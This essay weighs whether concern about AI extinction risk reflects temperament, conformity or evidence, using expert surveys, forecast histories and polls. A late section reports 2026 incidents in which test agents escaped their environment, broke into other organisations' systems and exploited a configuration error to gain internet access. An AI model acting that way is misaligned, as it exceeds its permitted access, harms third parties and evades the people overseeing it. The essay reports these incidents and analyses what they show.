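Jo advises clinicians to judge whether a patient's fear is out of proportion to the actual threat. For a fear of job loss, they can at least look at the patient's occupation, but to judge a fear of extinction they would have to know how large the risk is, which experts dispute. A psychiatrist can still find out whether the patient sleeps, goes to work and can consider that he might be wrong.

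People's feelings about AI also depend on what they believe about it. In experiments reported in *Suspicious of AI?*, Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025) asked participants to consider AI in a shop or a bank, varying how independently the AI operated and how closely its interests matched the user's. When the AI was more autonomous, participants believed more strongly in conspiracy theories about AI, such as the idea that it collects information to control humanity. In most cases, a stronger sense of threat to society helped explain the effect. Participants were randomly assigned to the descriptions they read, so temperament can't explain the difference.

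The same research also gives some support to the theory that worry about AI comes from temperament. In a survey of 300 people, those who suspected governments and companies of using AI against the public also tended to suspect AI itself of plotting (a correlation of 0.78). That looks more like general suspicion than two separate conclusions about technology.

Temperament may also influence optimism about AI. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence*, a study of 543 people in several countries, examined overly rosy views of AI alongside locus of control, which is how much people feel they control their own lives. The measure of rosiness overlapped strongly with simple questions about whether people felt positive or negative about AI, so it may show who likes AI. Judging whether their view is too rosy requires knowing how dangerous AI is.

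All these participants were members of the public. To test whether temperament explains AI researchers' concern, psychologists would have to give the researchers a personality questionnaire, ask for their p(doom), and compare those who know the arguments equally well.

### What experts have heard of

Severin Field measured what specialists know in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about one in ten replied. People interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

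Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from ordinary machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives an AI reason to protect itself, which is a central step in the argument for extinction risk. 63% of the experts had never heard of the term or had only heard of it.

Another term was "scalable oversight", which covers ways to supervise AI systems more capable than the people in charge of them. Among experts who knew this term at least fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

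Field suggests that some experts may be sceptical because they don't know the safety literature, rather than because they reject it. If so, the worried experts became worried by learning the arguments. But worried people also have more reason to read about AI safety, and people who join the community pick up its vocabulary along with its opinions. Most people who can explain transubstantiation, the doctrine that bread and wine become the body and blood of Christ, are probably Christians, since few others have had a reason to learn the word. People who can explain herd immunity are probably keener than average on vaccines, in many cases partly because they understand it. Field tested the experts' knowledge only once, so the survey can't show whether they became worried before or after learning the arguments.

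The 15% also represents very few people. About 23% of the sample, or some 26 people, knew scalable oversight well. Only about four of them agreed with the statement about the off switch, compared with about 35 of the other 85. Roughly ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey. Their answers on the off switch averaged 1.29, where 1 meant strong disagreement. If all ten knew the term well and none agreed, excluding them would leave about 4 in 16, or 25%, compared with 41% of those less familiar with the term. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size in groups this small.

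Knowledge explains little of the disagreement in the whole sample. Experts more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. The most concerned experts were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts, which critics can cite when they argue that worried people don't understand real systems.

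Many experts don't fit into either camp. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least 20% must therefore have agreed with both statements, a view close to Valentine's.

Field also ran an experiment, which, unlike a single survey, can separate persuasion from selection. Each expert read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a Wired article about preventing misuse of AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but Field could not show that the warnings had caused the increase.

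This result is weak evidence that good arguments aren't enough to change minds, because only 87 people got that far in the survey, or about 22 for each passage. A sample that small could easily miss a modest effect. Five minutes is also very little time to change an expert's mind. One reader objected that the passage extended a line on a graph, and that the same reasoning about computer chips would eventually predict transistors smaller than physics allows. If that objection is sound, the reader was right to resist the argument.

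### Those who have thought more

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran a much larger survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Katja Grace and colleagues published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The familiar 5% median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment comes from this survey. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher figures.

Researchers who said they had thought a lot about the question gave a median estimate of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. As in Field's survey, thinking about the risk may make people worry, or worry may lead them to think about it.

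Another part of the survey makes simple anxiety a less likely explanation. The researchers surveyed divided 100% probability among five outcomes of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. Those who had thought more about the subject gave a median of 15% to an extremely good outcome, compared with 10% among those who had thought less. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both groups. If anxiety had led the first group to think more about the subject, we would expect them to be less hopeful than their colleagues. The figures fit better with people who have concluded that AI will matter enormously, though some of them may be very hopeful and others very alarmed.

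Researchers in companies and researchers in universities both gave a median estimate of 5%. If the wish to sell AI raised people's estimates, as critics have suggested, company staff should have given higher ones, although this motive might affect executives more than the people who answered this survey. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10%, twice that of researchers from North America or Europe. If the fear came mainly from Christian ideas about the end of the world, another of the critics' theories, the North American and European estimates should have been higher than the Asian ones.

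These answers are now three years old, and they may mean less than they appear to. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that people inside an AI lab may say 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. A researcher who has no idea can therefore give the same answer as one who spent a month working it out.

### An evening at Harvard

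On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after the event. Soares made his case for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised objections for about 35 minutes. One objection was that language models learn from what people write, so they may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

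About 180 people attended, and the study matched 89 who answered the same anonymous questions before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. The mean rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The median makes the effect look larger than it was, because it moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which the study reports as a rise from 50% to 70%.

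The change depended on how much people had already heard about the arguments:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

If arguments change minds, newcomers should move most, because they have the most to learn, and experts should hardly move. But newcomers also have the least reason to trust their own judgement over that of a confident author with an attentive audience. Anonymous answers reduce the pressure to please the author, though people may still treat how the audience reacts as evidence. The two experts who moved down may have found Kestin's objections stronger than Soares's replies, but two people are too few to support a conclusion.

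Before Soares spoke, newcomers thought extinction or disempowerment was about as likely as not, roughly the same estimate as people who had read a great deal gave, although the newcomers had heard little of the case for it. Their view may have come from the news, films or a generally gloomy outlook, and people who thought the idea silly were less likely to attend. By the end, the people who knew least tended to give higher estimates than those who knew most. A critic can fairly ask whether the newcomers would have lowered their estimates again after reading as much as the experts had.

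The audience was not typical of Harvard students or American voters. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023. About 40% of 273 students agreed with it in a 2024 survey by Harvard's undergraduate association, and 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed in a 2023 poll.

The study also had no control group. People may raise their estimates after any serious hour-long talk on the subject, whoever gives it. The organisers could have randomly assigned people to hear either Soares or a sceptic such as Andrew Ng. If newcomers' estimates had fallen after Ng's talk as much as they rose after Soares's, the result would have depended mainly on the speaker. A second survey a month later would have shown whether the effect lasted. Soares also had an interest in the result, because he gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study.

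### People who have already chosen a side

Newcomers at Harvard changed their minds in an hour, but people with settled views can argue for weeks and hardly change theirs. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and published the results in 2024 as "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk". The concerned participants were specialists in the field, and most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group's views had moved much closer to the other's by the end of their discussions.

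If conformity shaped the AI forecasters' estimates, those estimates should have moved closer together than they did. In 1935 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif had people in a dark room estimate aloud how far a point of light had moved. The light was not moving, but people who sat together soon settled on similar figures. The AI forecasters did not converge in this way, though each may have felt more loyalty to colleagues outside the project than to the opponents in it.

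The result is also some evidence against the view that the better argument wins. Perhaps both sides had already heard the main arguments. Their forecasts were much closer for the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years. Many of the sceptics evidently found disaster plausible but didn't expect it this century.

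In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the points on which AI optimists and pessimists disagree. They collected what guests said about AI on Lex Fridman's interview podcast between 2018 and March 2026. They used language models to break each guest's argument into premises and sort these into five types: present facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and values. The models then compared optimistic with pessimistic arguments and identified the premises at the root of each disagreement.

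On existential risk, claims about cause and effect made up 29% of all the premises but 40% of those at the root of disagreements. Forecasts made up 11% of the premises and 26% of the roots. Claims about present facts and claims about values were each at the root of disagreements less often than their share of the premises would suggest.

LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree on the current state of the technology. But LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, and thinks people will have AI assistants that block hostile systems much as a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep modifying themselves, and thinks a single fatal failure would leave no second chance.

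Evidence could eventually settle who is right about these forecasts and causal claims, which it could not do if people differed only in their values. But forecasts and causal claims are also where mood can have the most influence. An anxious researcher and a calm one can agree on every fact about today's AI and still expect different futures. Koçak and colleagues analyse the reasons that speakers give and make no claim about why they give them. Those reasons may not be what led the speakers to their views, since the shoppers who had to choose between identical stockings also gave reasons for their choices.

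The podcast offers little evidence of conformity, because each side used more than 30 different lines of argument. Twelve speakers made the most common pessimistic argument, in which a superintelligence pursues goals that leave no place for humans. But guests on a single podcast are an unusual sample, and people invited for their ideas may well be more original than their followers. The use of language models to sort the arguments is less of a concern, since two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 they checked.

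### Saving for old age

People can say anything in a survey, so critics sometimes ask whether believers act on what they say, and in particular whether they still pay into a pension.

At most levels of concern, people worried about AI extinction should still save for retirement. A 35-year-old woman might think there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone before she is 65. An American man of her age already has roughly a one-in-six chance of dying before 65 from ordinary causes, and nobody advises him to spend everything now. A researcher with a p(doom) of 10% or 20% can therefore save for retirement without being a hypocrite. Saving would be much stranger for Yudkowsky, whose p(doom) is above 95%.

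Failing to save isn't strong evidence of sincerity either, because people enjoy spending money and plenty of 28-year-olds with no opinion about AI have no pension. A better test would follow the same people over time. An AI company could, with its staff's consent, check whether their pension contributions fall as their p(doom) rises. It would have to account for the value of their shares, since people who expect to be rich at 40 may see less need for a pension.

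Bets have a similar weakness. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. In effect, Yudkowsky was borrowing at about 5.5% a year above inflation. People borrow on credit cards at higher rates, so accepting these terms doesn't show that he expected the world to end.

Resigning from a well-paid job, as Coxon did, is more convincing. But a financial sacrifice can only rule out the theory that people are pretending. People may be equally sincere, and equally willing to empty their pension funds, whether they fear AI because they are anxious by nature, because they picked up the fear from friends or because they reasoned their way to it.

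### What each explanation predicts

The studies of beliefs are more useful here, although temperament, conformity and argument often predict much the same result.

| Study | If temperament causes concern | If conformity causes it | If arguments cause it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *P(doom) versus AI optimism* | Anxious people take a darker view, whatever they know | People share their friends' view, whatever their personality | Personality matters little among people who know the same arguments | Neurotic and lonely people took a darker view |
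| Field: knowledge | Worried experts read more about safety | Experts pick up the terms and the worry from the same colleagues | Experts worry more once they learn the ideas | Experts who knew the terms worried more |
| Field: passages | No passage has much effect | A passage has little effect on someone reading alone | Warnings raise concern more than the news article | No clear difference, in small groups |
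| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | Worriers think about the risk more and are less hopeful | Estimates differ between workplaces with different cultures | People who think more about the risk come to rate it higher | Those who had thought more gave higher estimates and were more hopeful; companies and universities did not differ |
| Kestin and Soares | Anxious people move most, however much they have read | Newcomers follow the room, then drift back | Newcomers move most, and the change lasts | Newcomers moved most; no later survey |
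| Forecasting Research Institute | Neither side moves | The two sides drift together | The side with weaker arguments moves, unless it has heard everything before | Neither side moved much |
| Koçak and colleagues | The sides accept the same facts but expect different futures | Each side repeats a few stock arguments | The sides dispute claims that evidence could settle | Disputes mostly about causes and forecasts, with many lines of argument |

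## Does the concern follow the evidence about AI?

Changes in concern about AI over time can help show whether it follows the evidence. A nervous flyer stays nervous after a year without a crash, and feels worse after a week of news about one. An engineer lowers her estimate of the danger after the safe year, and raises it after a crash only if the cause could affect other planes. If concern about extinction risk is a mood, it should grow when people talk about AI more, and good news shouldn't reduce it. If it is a response to evidence, it should rise with new evidence of danger and fall with new evidence of safety.

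The second requirement follows from probability theory. Suppose a reader puts the risk at 10%. She thinks an AI company's own agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) have a 90% chance of breaking into somebody else's computers this year if the risk is real, and a 60% chance if it isn't. A break-in should then raise her estimate to about 14%, and a year without one should lower it to about 3%. She isn't weighing the evidence if she would cite a break-in but ignore a year without one.

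### A stop-loss order for January 2028

Valentine thinks the alarm about AI does not follow the evidence. In mid-2025 he predicted that in 2028 rationalists would be saying human-level AI was a little further off than they had once thought, but still just around the corner. In his view, the alarm would seem to have risen again but would only have repeated itself.

In *Consider chilling out in 2028* he therefore proposed a kind of stop-loss order. Investors use these to sell a share automatically if its price falls to a level they chose in advance, so that they can't talk themselves out of selling. If the situation in January 2028 felt much as it had in 2025, he wanted the community to pause and seriously reconsider its focus on doom. He admitted that he couldn't define this condition exactly and asked readers to help.

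The main objection was that 2028 is too early. Many worried people seemed to expect the crucial years in the 2030s, so reaching 2028 without a disaster would not surprise them. Suppose a woman puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, and thinks 4 of those 20 points fall before 2028. If nothing happens by then, she should lower her estimate to about 17%. A man who also says 20%, but puts 16 of the points before 2028, should drop to about 5%. The checkpoint is therefore a fair test of people who expected disaster by 2027, but a weak test of everyone else. One commenter suggested 2032 or 2034 instead, because he expected growth in computing power to slow around 2030.

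Valentine replied that his critics had missed the point. He expected 2028 to look worse, not fine, and he wanted people to agree in advance on signs that would show whether the world or their own distress made it look that way. He also worried that people who put off the check for ten years would find a reason to put it off again. That worry is reasonable, but if superintelligence came ten years later than people expected, the delay wouldn't show that AI is safe. As a commenter pointed out, people may still be unable to control it.

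A further difficulty, which Valentine raised himself, is that a warning people heed can look like a false alarm, as with the computer failures feared in 2000. If the events of "AI 2027" don't happen, its defenders can say that the scenario went viral and changed what companies and governments did. They may be right, but the pauses that AI companies had announced by December 2026 would add up to a few months at most, which could not explain why a forecast was wrong by three years.

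### Dates that moved later and earlier

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the people behind "AI 2027", provide the most useful record of changing forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives their median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the dates by which they thought there was a 50% chance that it would exist. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The two earliest figures are rough reconstructions.

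| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | no record |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Until early 2025, forecasters mostly moved their dates earlier, which a critic could take for Valentine's rising tone. But in doing so they were admitting that their previous dates were too late, so if they were biased, it was towards reacting too little. Lifland gave a specific reason in 2022, when he wrote that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated how quickly models would improve on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

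"AI 2027" made its authors famous in April 2025. An early date suited their campaign, but over the next nine months Kokotajlo's median forecast moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. In this case, at least, Kokotajlo's mood seems to have followed his forecast. He told Valentine's readers that it had been "really nice, psychologically" to see his timelines lengthen, which had not happened between 2020 and 2024.

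Early in 2026 they changed direction again because AI had improved at programming faster than they expected, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group relies heavily on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kokotajlo had thought this length was doubling every five and a half months and now thought it was doubling every four. He also lowered his estimate of the length of task AI must manage before it can replace a company's programmers, from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. The doubling time comes from measurements, but a person's mood could easily affect how impressed they are. But another researcher, commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), said that thinking more carefully had moved their own dates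 slightly later.

AI Futures Project's August 2026 update moved its dates slightly earlier. Three methods of forecasting when AI could replace programmers gave similar answers. The group took some encouragement from this, but concedes that it may have unconsciously chosen figures that confirmed its existing views.

Lifland's notes also contain some evidence of social influence. When his median moved from 2038 to 2035 in 2024, he attributed this at least partly to spending a lot of time around people who expected AGI sooner. They may have given him good reasons, or he may simply have drifted towards their view. In 2021 he had corrected for this by assuming that people in AI safety lean towards early dates.

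The whole field has had similar swings. Wiblin (2026) recalls that after OpenAI released its first "reasoning" models, many people in AI came to expect transformative AI soon in early 2025, but by the end of the year they expected it even later than they had before the shift. He wondered whether this was mood, confusion or a series of surprising results. Fashion is probably part of the explanation when so many people change their minds together, but a mood that only ever intensified would not explain the retreat in late 2025.

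Valentine can fairly claim to have predicted some of this, because the dates slipped in 2025 while the authors kept warning about AI. The medians are also forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and someone can move that date by five years without changing their p(doom). Few people have kept an equally careful record of their p(doom). One commenter on Valentine's post came close. In the mid-2000s, this person expected superintelligence between 2035 and 2045, but by about 2018 had moved away from that view because AI had produced nothing like ChatGPT. GPT-3 made the commenter nervous again, and a later model led them back to their original forecast.

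### About two years away since 2023

The record of the forecasting site Metaculus fits Valentine's loop better. Its question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* has been open since January 2020. To count, a single system must pass several tests, including a conversation test, a mathematics exam and an old Atari game. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the forecasts for 2020 and 2023, and stored copies of the question give the rest.

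| When | Median forecast | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2051 | about 31 years |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | 2.5 years |
| February 2025 | October 2027 | 2.7 years |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | 1.8 years |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | 2.1 years |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | 10 months |

From 2023 to the summer of 2026, people consistently expected weakly general AI in about two years. It had not arrived by the end of January 2026, so on this question, at least, they had clearly expected it too soon.

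But shared fear is an unlikely cause, because the site's users aren't especially worried. On the same list in October 2026, Metaculus showed a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. That number may be too low, because forecasters who correctly predicted extinction wouldn't be alive to be rewarded. The odd mix of tests may explain part of the delay, since AI companies have little reason to show that one product can pass all of them.

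Then, between July and October 2026, the forecast date moved almost a year earlier. Coxon's resignation thread and several new models appeared in those three months, so forecasters may have been responding to either. If the date is two years away again in January 2028, Valentine will have a stronger case.

### Forecasters who expected too little

Other forecasts have underestimated AI progress. In 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict how well AI would do on a set of difficult competition mathematics problems. They expected the best model to score about 13% by June 2022. It scored 50%, which they hadn't expected until 2025.

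In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI specialists how likely an AI was to achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. The superforecasters' average estimate was 2.3%, and the specialists' was 8.6%. Two companies announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. The superforecasters, who were less worried about AI, were further off. But this is only one result, and skill at olympiad problems doesn't make an AI dangerous.

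Some predictions from inside the AI industry look too early, and people who take the danger seriously sometimes reject alarming forecasts, even from a leading company. Anthropic has said that it expects "powerful AI" by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published by the AI safety group Redwood Research, tries to make that prediction precise enough to check and gives it about a 6% chance of coming true. It gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but says it would have been better to make intermediate ones too.

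"AI 2027" was graded in August 2026 by its own authors, who estimated that AI was progressing at roughly 70% to 90% of the speed the scenario described. They had also expected China to combine its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, but saw no sign that it had. They said their biggest error was about public attention, which had not increased at all in the survey they were using.

### Attention and capability

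Capability has grown much more steadily than attention. By METR's measure, GPT-4, released in March 2023, could manage tasks that take a skilled person three and a half minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could manage tasks of about 12 hours, roughly 200 times as long. METR's estimates are unreliable for the longest tasks, but the growth was obviously large.

Public interest did not follow this curve. Hinton's resignation, the open letter and the one-sentence statement all came in 2023. Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew far fewer views than Leike's on leaving OpenAI in 2024, although models had become far more capable in between. At one point, traders on the prediction site Manifold gave a 63% chance to a Forbes columnist's prediction for 2026, *Discourse about AGI and superintelligence will become less fashionable and less common*. Coxon's thread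 followed, and Lichtenberg reports that within about two days the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell".

If public attention drove specialists' concern, their concern should have risen in 2023 and fallen by early 2026. AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5% in a 2022 survey and 5% in late 2023, after the most publicity the subject had ever had. Respondents tend to give round numbers, so the 5% could hide small changes. Over the same period, their median date for machines that could do every task better than people moved from 2060 to 2047. Kokotajlo and Lifland became less alarmed about timing while their scenario was famous, and more alarmed in the months when hardly anyone noticed Sharma. Specialists' views did not follow public attention, which is some of the best evidence against the mood hypothesis.

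Polls don't show that the public caught a sudden fear of extinction from Coxon, either. A YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults in October 2025 found that 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). That was eleven months before his thread. Polls taken in the weeks after it gave very different results:

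- About two thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).
- 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
- 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

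The pollsters asked different questions, and the gap between 33% and 73% is so wide that wording must matter a great deal. These numbers therefore don't establish that belief in extinction rose after September.

Extinction is also far from people's main worry about AI. In the poll that produced the 33%, 73% of respondents saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening them. Chapman University's annual survey of fears put AI in the top ten for the first time in 2026, but those fears were about harm to politics and the economy. Researchers gathered the answers in the spring, before that summer's incidents, and people who use AI a lot worried less, according to Marketplace's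 *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, whereas a public panicking about doomsday would be expected to want it stopped.

### The agents that broke out

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, some of them got out of the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. METR investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test. Later that month, Anthropic said that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly, and in September it disclosed a fourth case. Also in September, an OpenAI model used a configuration error during its training to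 get limited internet access.

The July attack would be hard to dismiss as marketing, because Hugging Face announced it before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible.

Both companies then slowed down. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. After the September incident it stopped training its most capable models, and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The company also built a central control system that can halt any model within 35 seconds of the decision to stop it. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart later in October.

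On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no safety incident had caused the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first and was moving more than 100 employees to safety, security and related work, while smaller experiments continued. A few hours later OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligence could surpass people.

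Pauses delay companies' work and cost them money, which suggests that the executives take some danger seriously. But a company might stop training because it fears lawsuits, regulators or another embarrassing break-in, even if it doesn't expect anyone to die. Anthropic had floated on the stock market eleven days before its announcement, after raising $81.3 billion. A critic who believes the sales theory could argue that a well-publicised delay reassures investors.

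The incidents do affect Valentine's checkpoint, which asked people to reconsider if the situation felt much the same in 2028. By the end of 2026 it already felt different. He had expected things to feel more dire whatever happened, but a break-in at another company is more than a change in how rationalists feel, because outsiders can investigate it.

### From break-ins to extinction

People have used the events of 2026 to support three different claims: that AI is advancing fast, that AI systems act against instructions, and that human extinction is likely.

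People who worry about AI extinction risk are right that AI is improving quickly. The evidence for this is strong. It comes from several kinds of measurement, and some of the forecasters who underestimated progress had no wish to alarm anyone. It is less clear how long the pace will last, or how well test scores reflect what a system can do in an ordinary office.

There is also good evidence that AI systems sometimes act against instructions. Companies have confirmed several cases, outsiders have investigated at least one, and the systems damaged other people's security. A sceptic can reply that some causes were ordinary human mistakes, such as a badly configured test, and that a handful of cases can't show how often agents misbehave in normal use. Both points are fair and make the problem look smaller or easier to fix, but they don't show that it is imaginary.

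The claim that extinction is likely has much less support than the other two, and sceptics are right that it does not follow from them. What the agents did in July was seriously wrong, but they were apparently trying to find out how the test worked. That does not show that they would kill people. Engineers stopped them, and OpenAI then built better controls. To cause extinction, AI would have to become far more capable than people, escape every attempt to correct it, and pursue something that kills everyone or leaves them no room to live. No event in 2026 tested whether all of this would happen.

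A believer can answer that the teenager won't be a thousand times more capable than his teachers in ten years. This makes fast progress and disobedience more worrying together than either would be alone. The incidents also fit an old prediction that systems would break rules their makers cared about in order to reach a goal. They fit the sceptics' expectations quite well too, since complicated software often does things nobody intended. The reader who began at 10% therefore has reason to move to about 14%, but not yet to 50%.

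### What to check by January 2028

A proper test of the mood hypothesis would need to follow the same people over time. Researchers could recruit 100 AI safety researchers who are worried about extinction and 100 AI researchers of similar experience who are not, and ask both groups for their p(doom) every month from early 2027. The question would specify the event and the deadline, so that the number always means the same thing. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI and has been rising by about 15 points a year, would be an adequate measure of progress.

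| What happens | Would support the mood hypothesis | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The index rises by less than 7 points in 2027 | The worried group's median p(doom) stays the same or rises | It falls by at least a fifth |
| Independent inspectors with full access find no new break-ins by agents at the leading companies in 2027 | The worried group's median stays the same or rises | It falls by at least a fifth |
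| A warning with no new facts gets more than 50 million views | The worried group's median rises by 5 points or more within a month | It moves by less than 1 point |
| A company publishes a serious incident that the press ignores | Neither group's median moves | Both groups' medians rise |
| In January 2028 Metaculus puts weakly general AI in 2030 or later | Worried researchers who had expected it by 2027 blame pauses that lasted only a few months | They say they were wrong and move their other forecasts later |

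Some of these things may not happen. If AI keeps improving at its present speed, nobody will learn how people worried about AI would have reacted to a slowdown. The thresholds are a matter of judgement, so critics and believers should agree on them before the results come in. To test concern among the wider public, YouGov could repeat its October 2025 question in the same words, once in a quiet month and once just after the next viral warning. If the share who expect AI to destroy humanity jumps after the warning and falls back within a few weeks, that would be good evidence that much of the public's concern is a passing mood.
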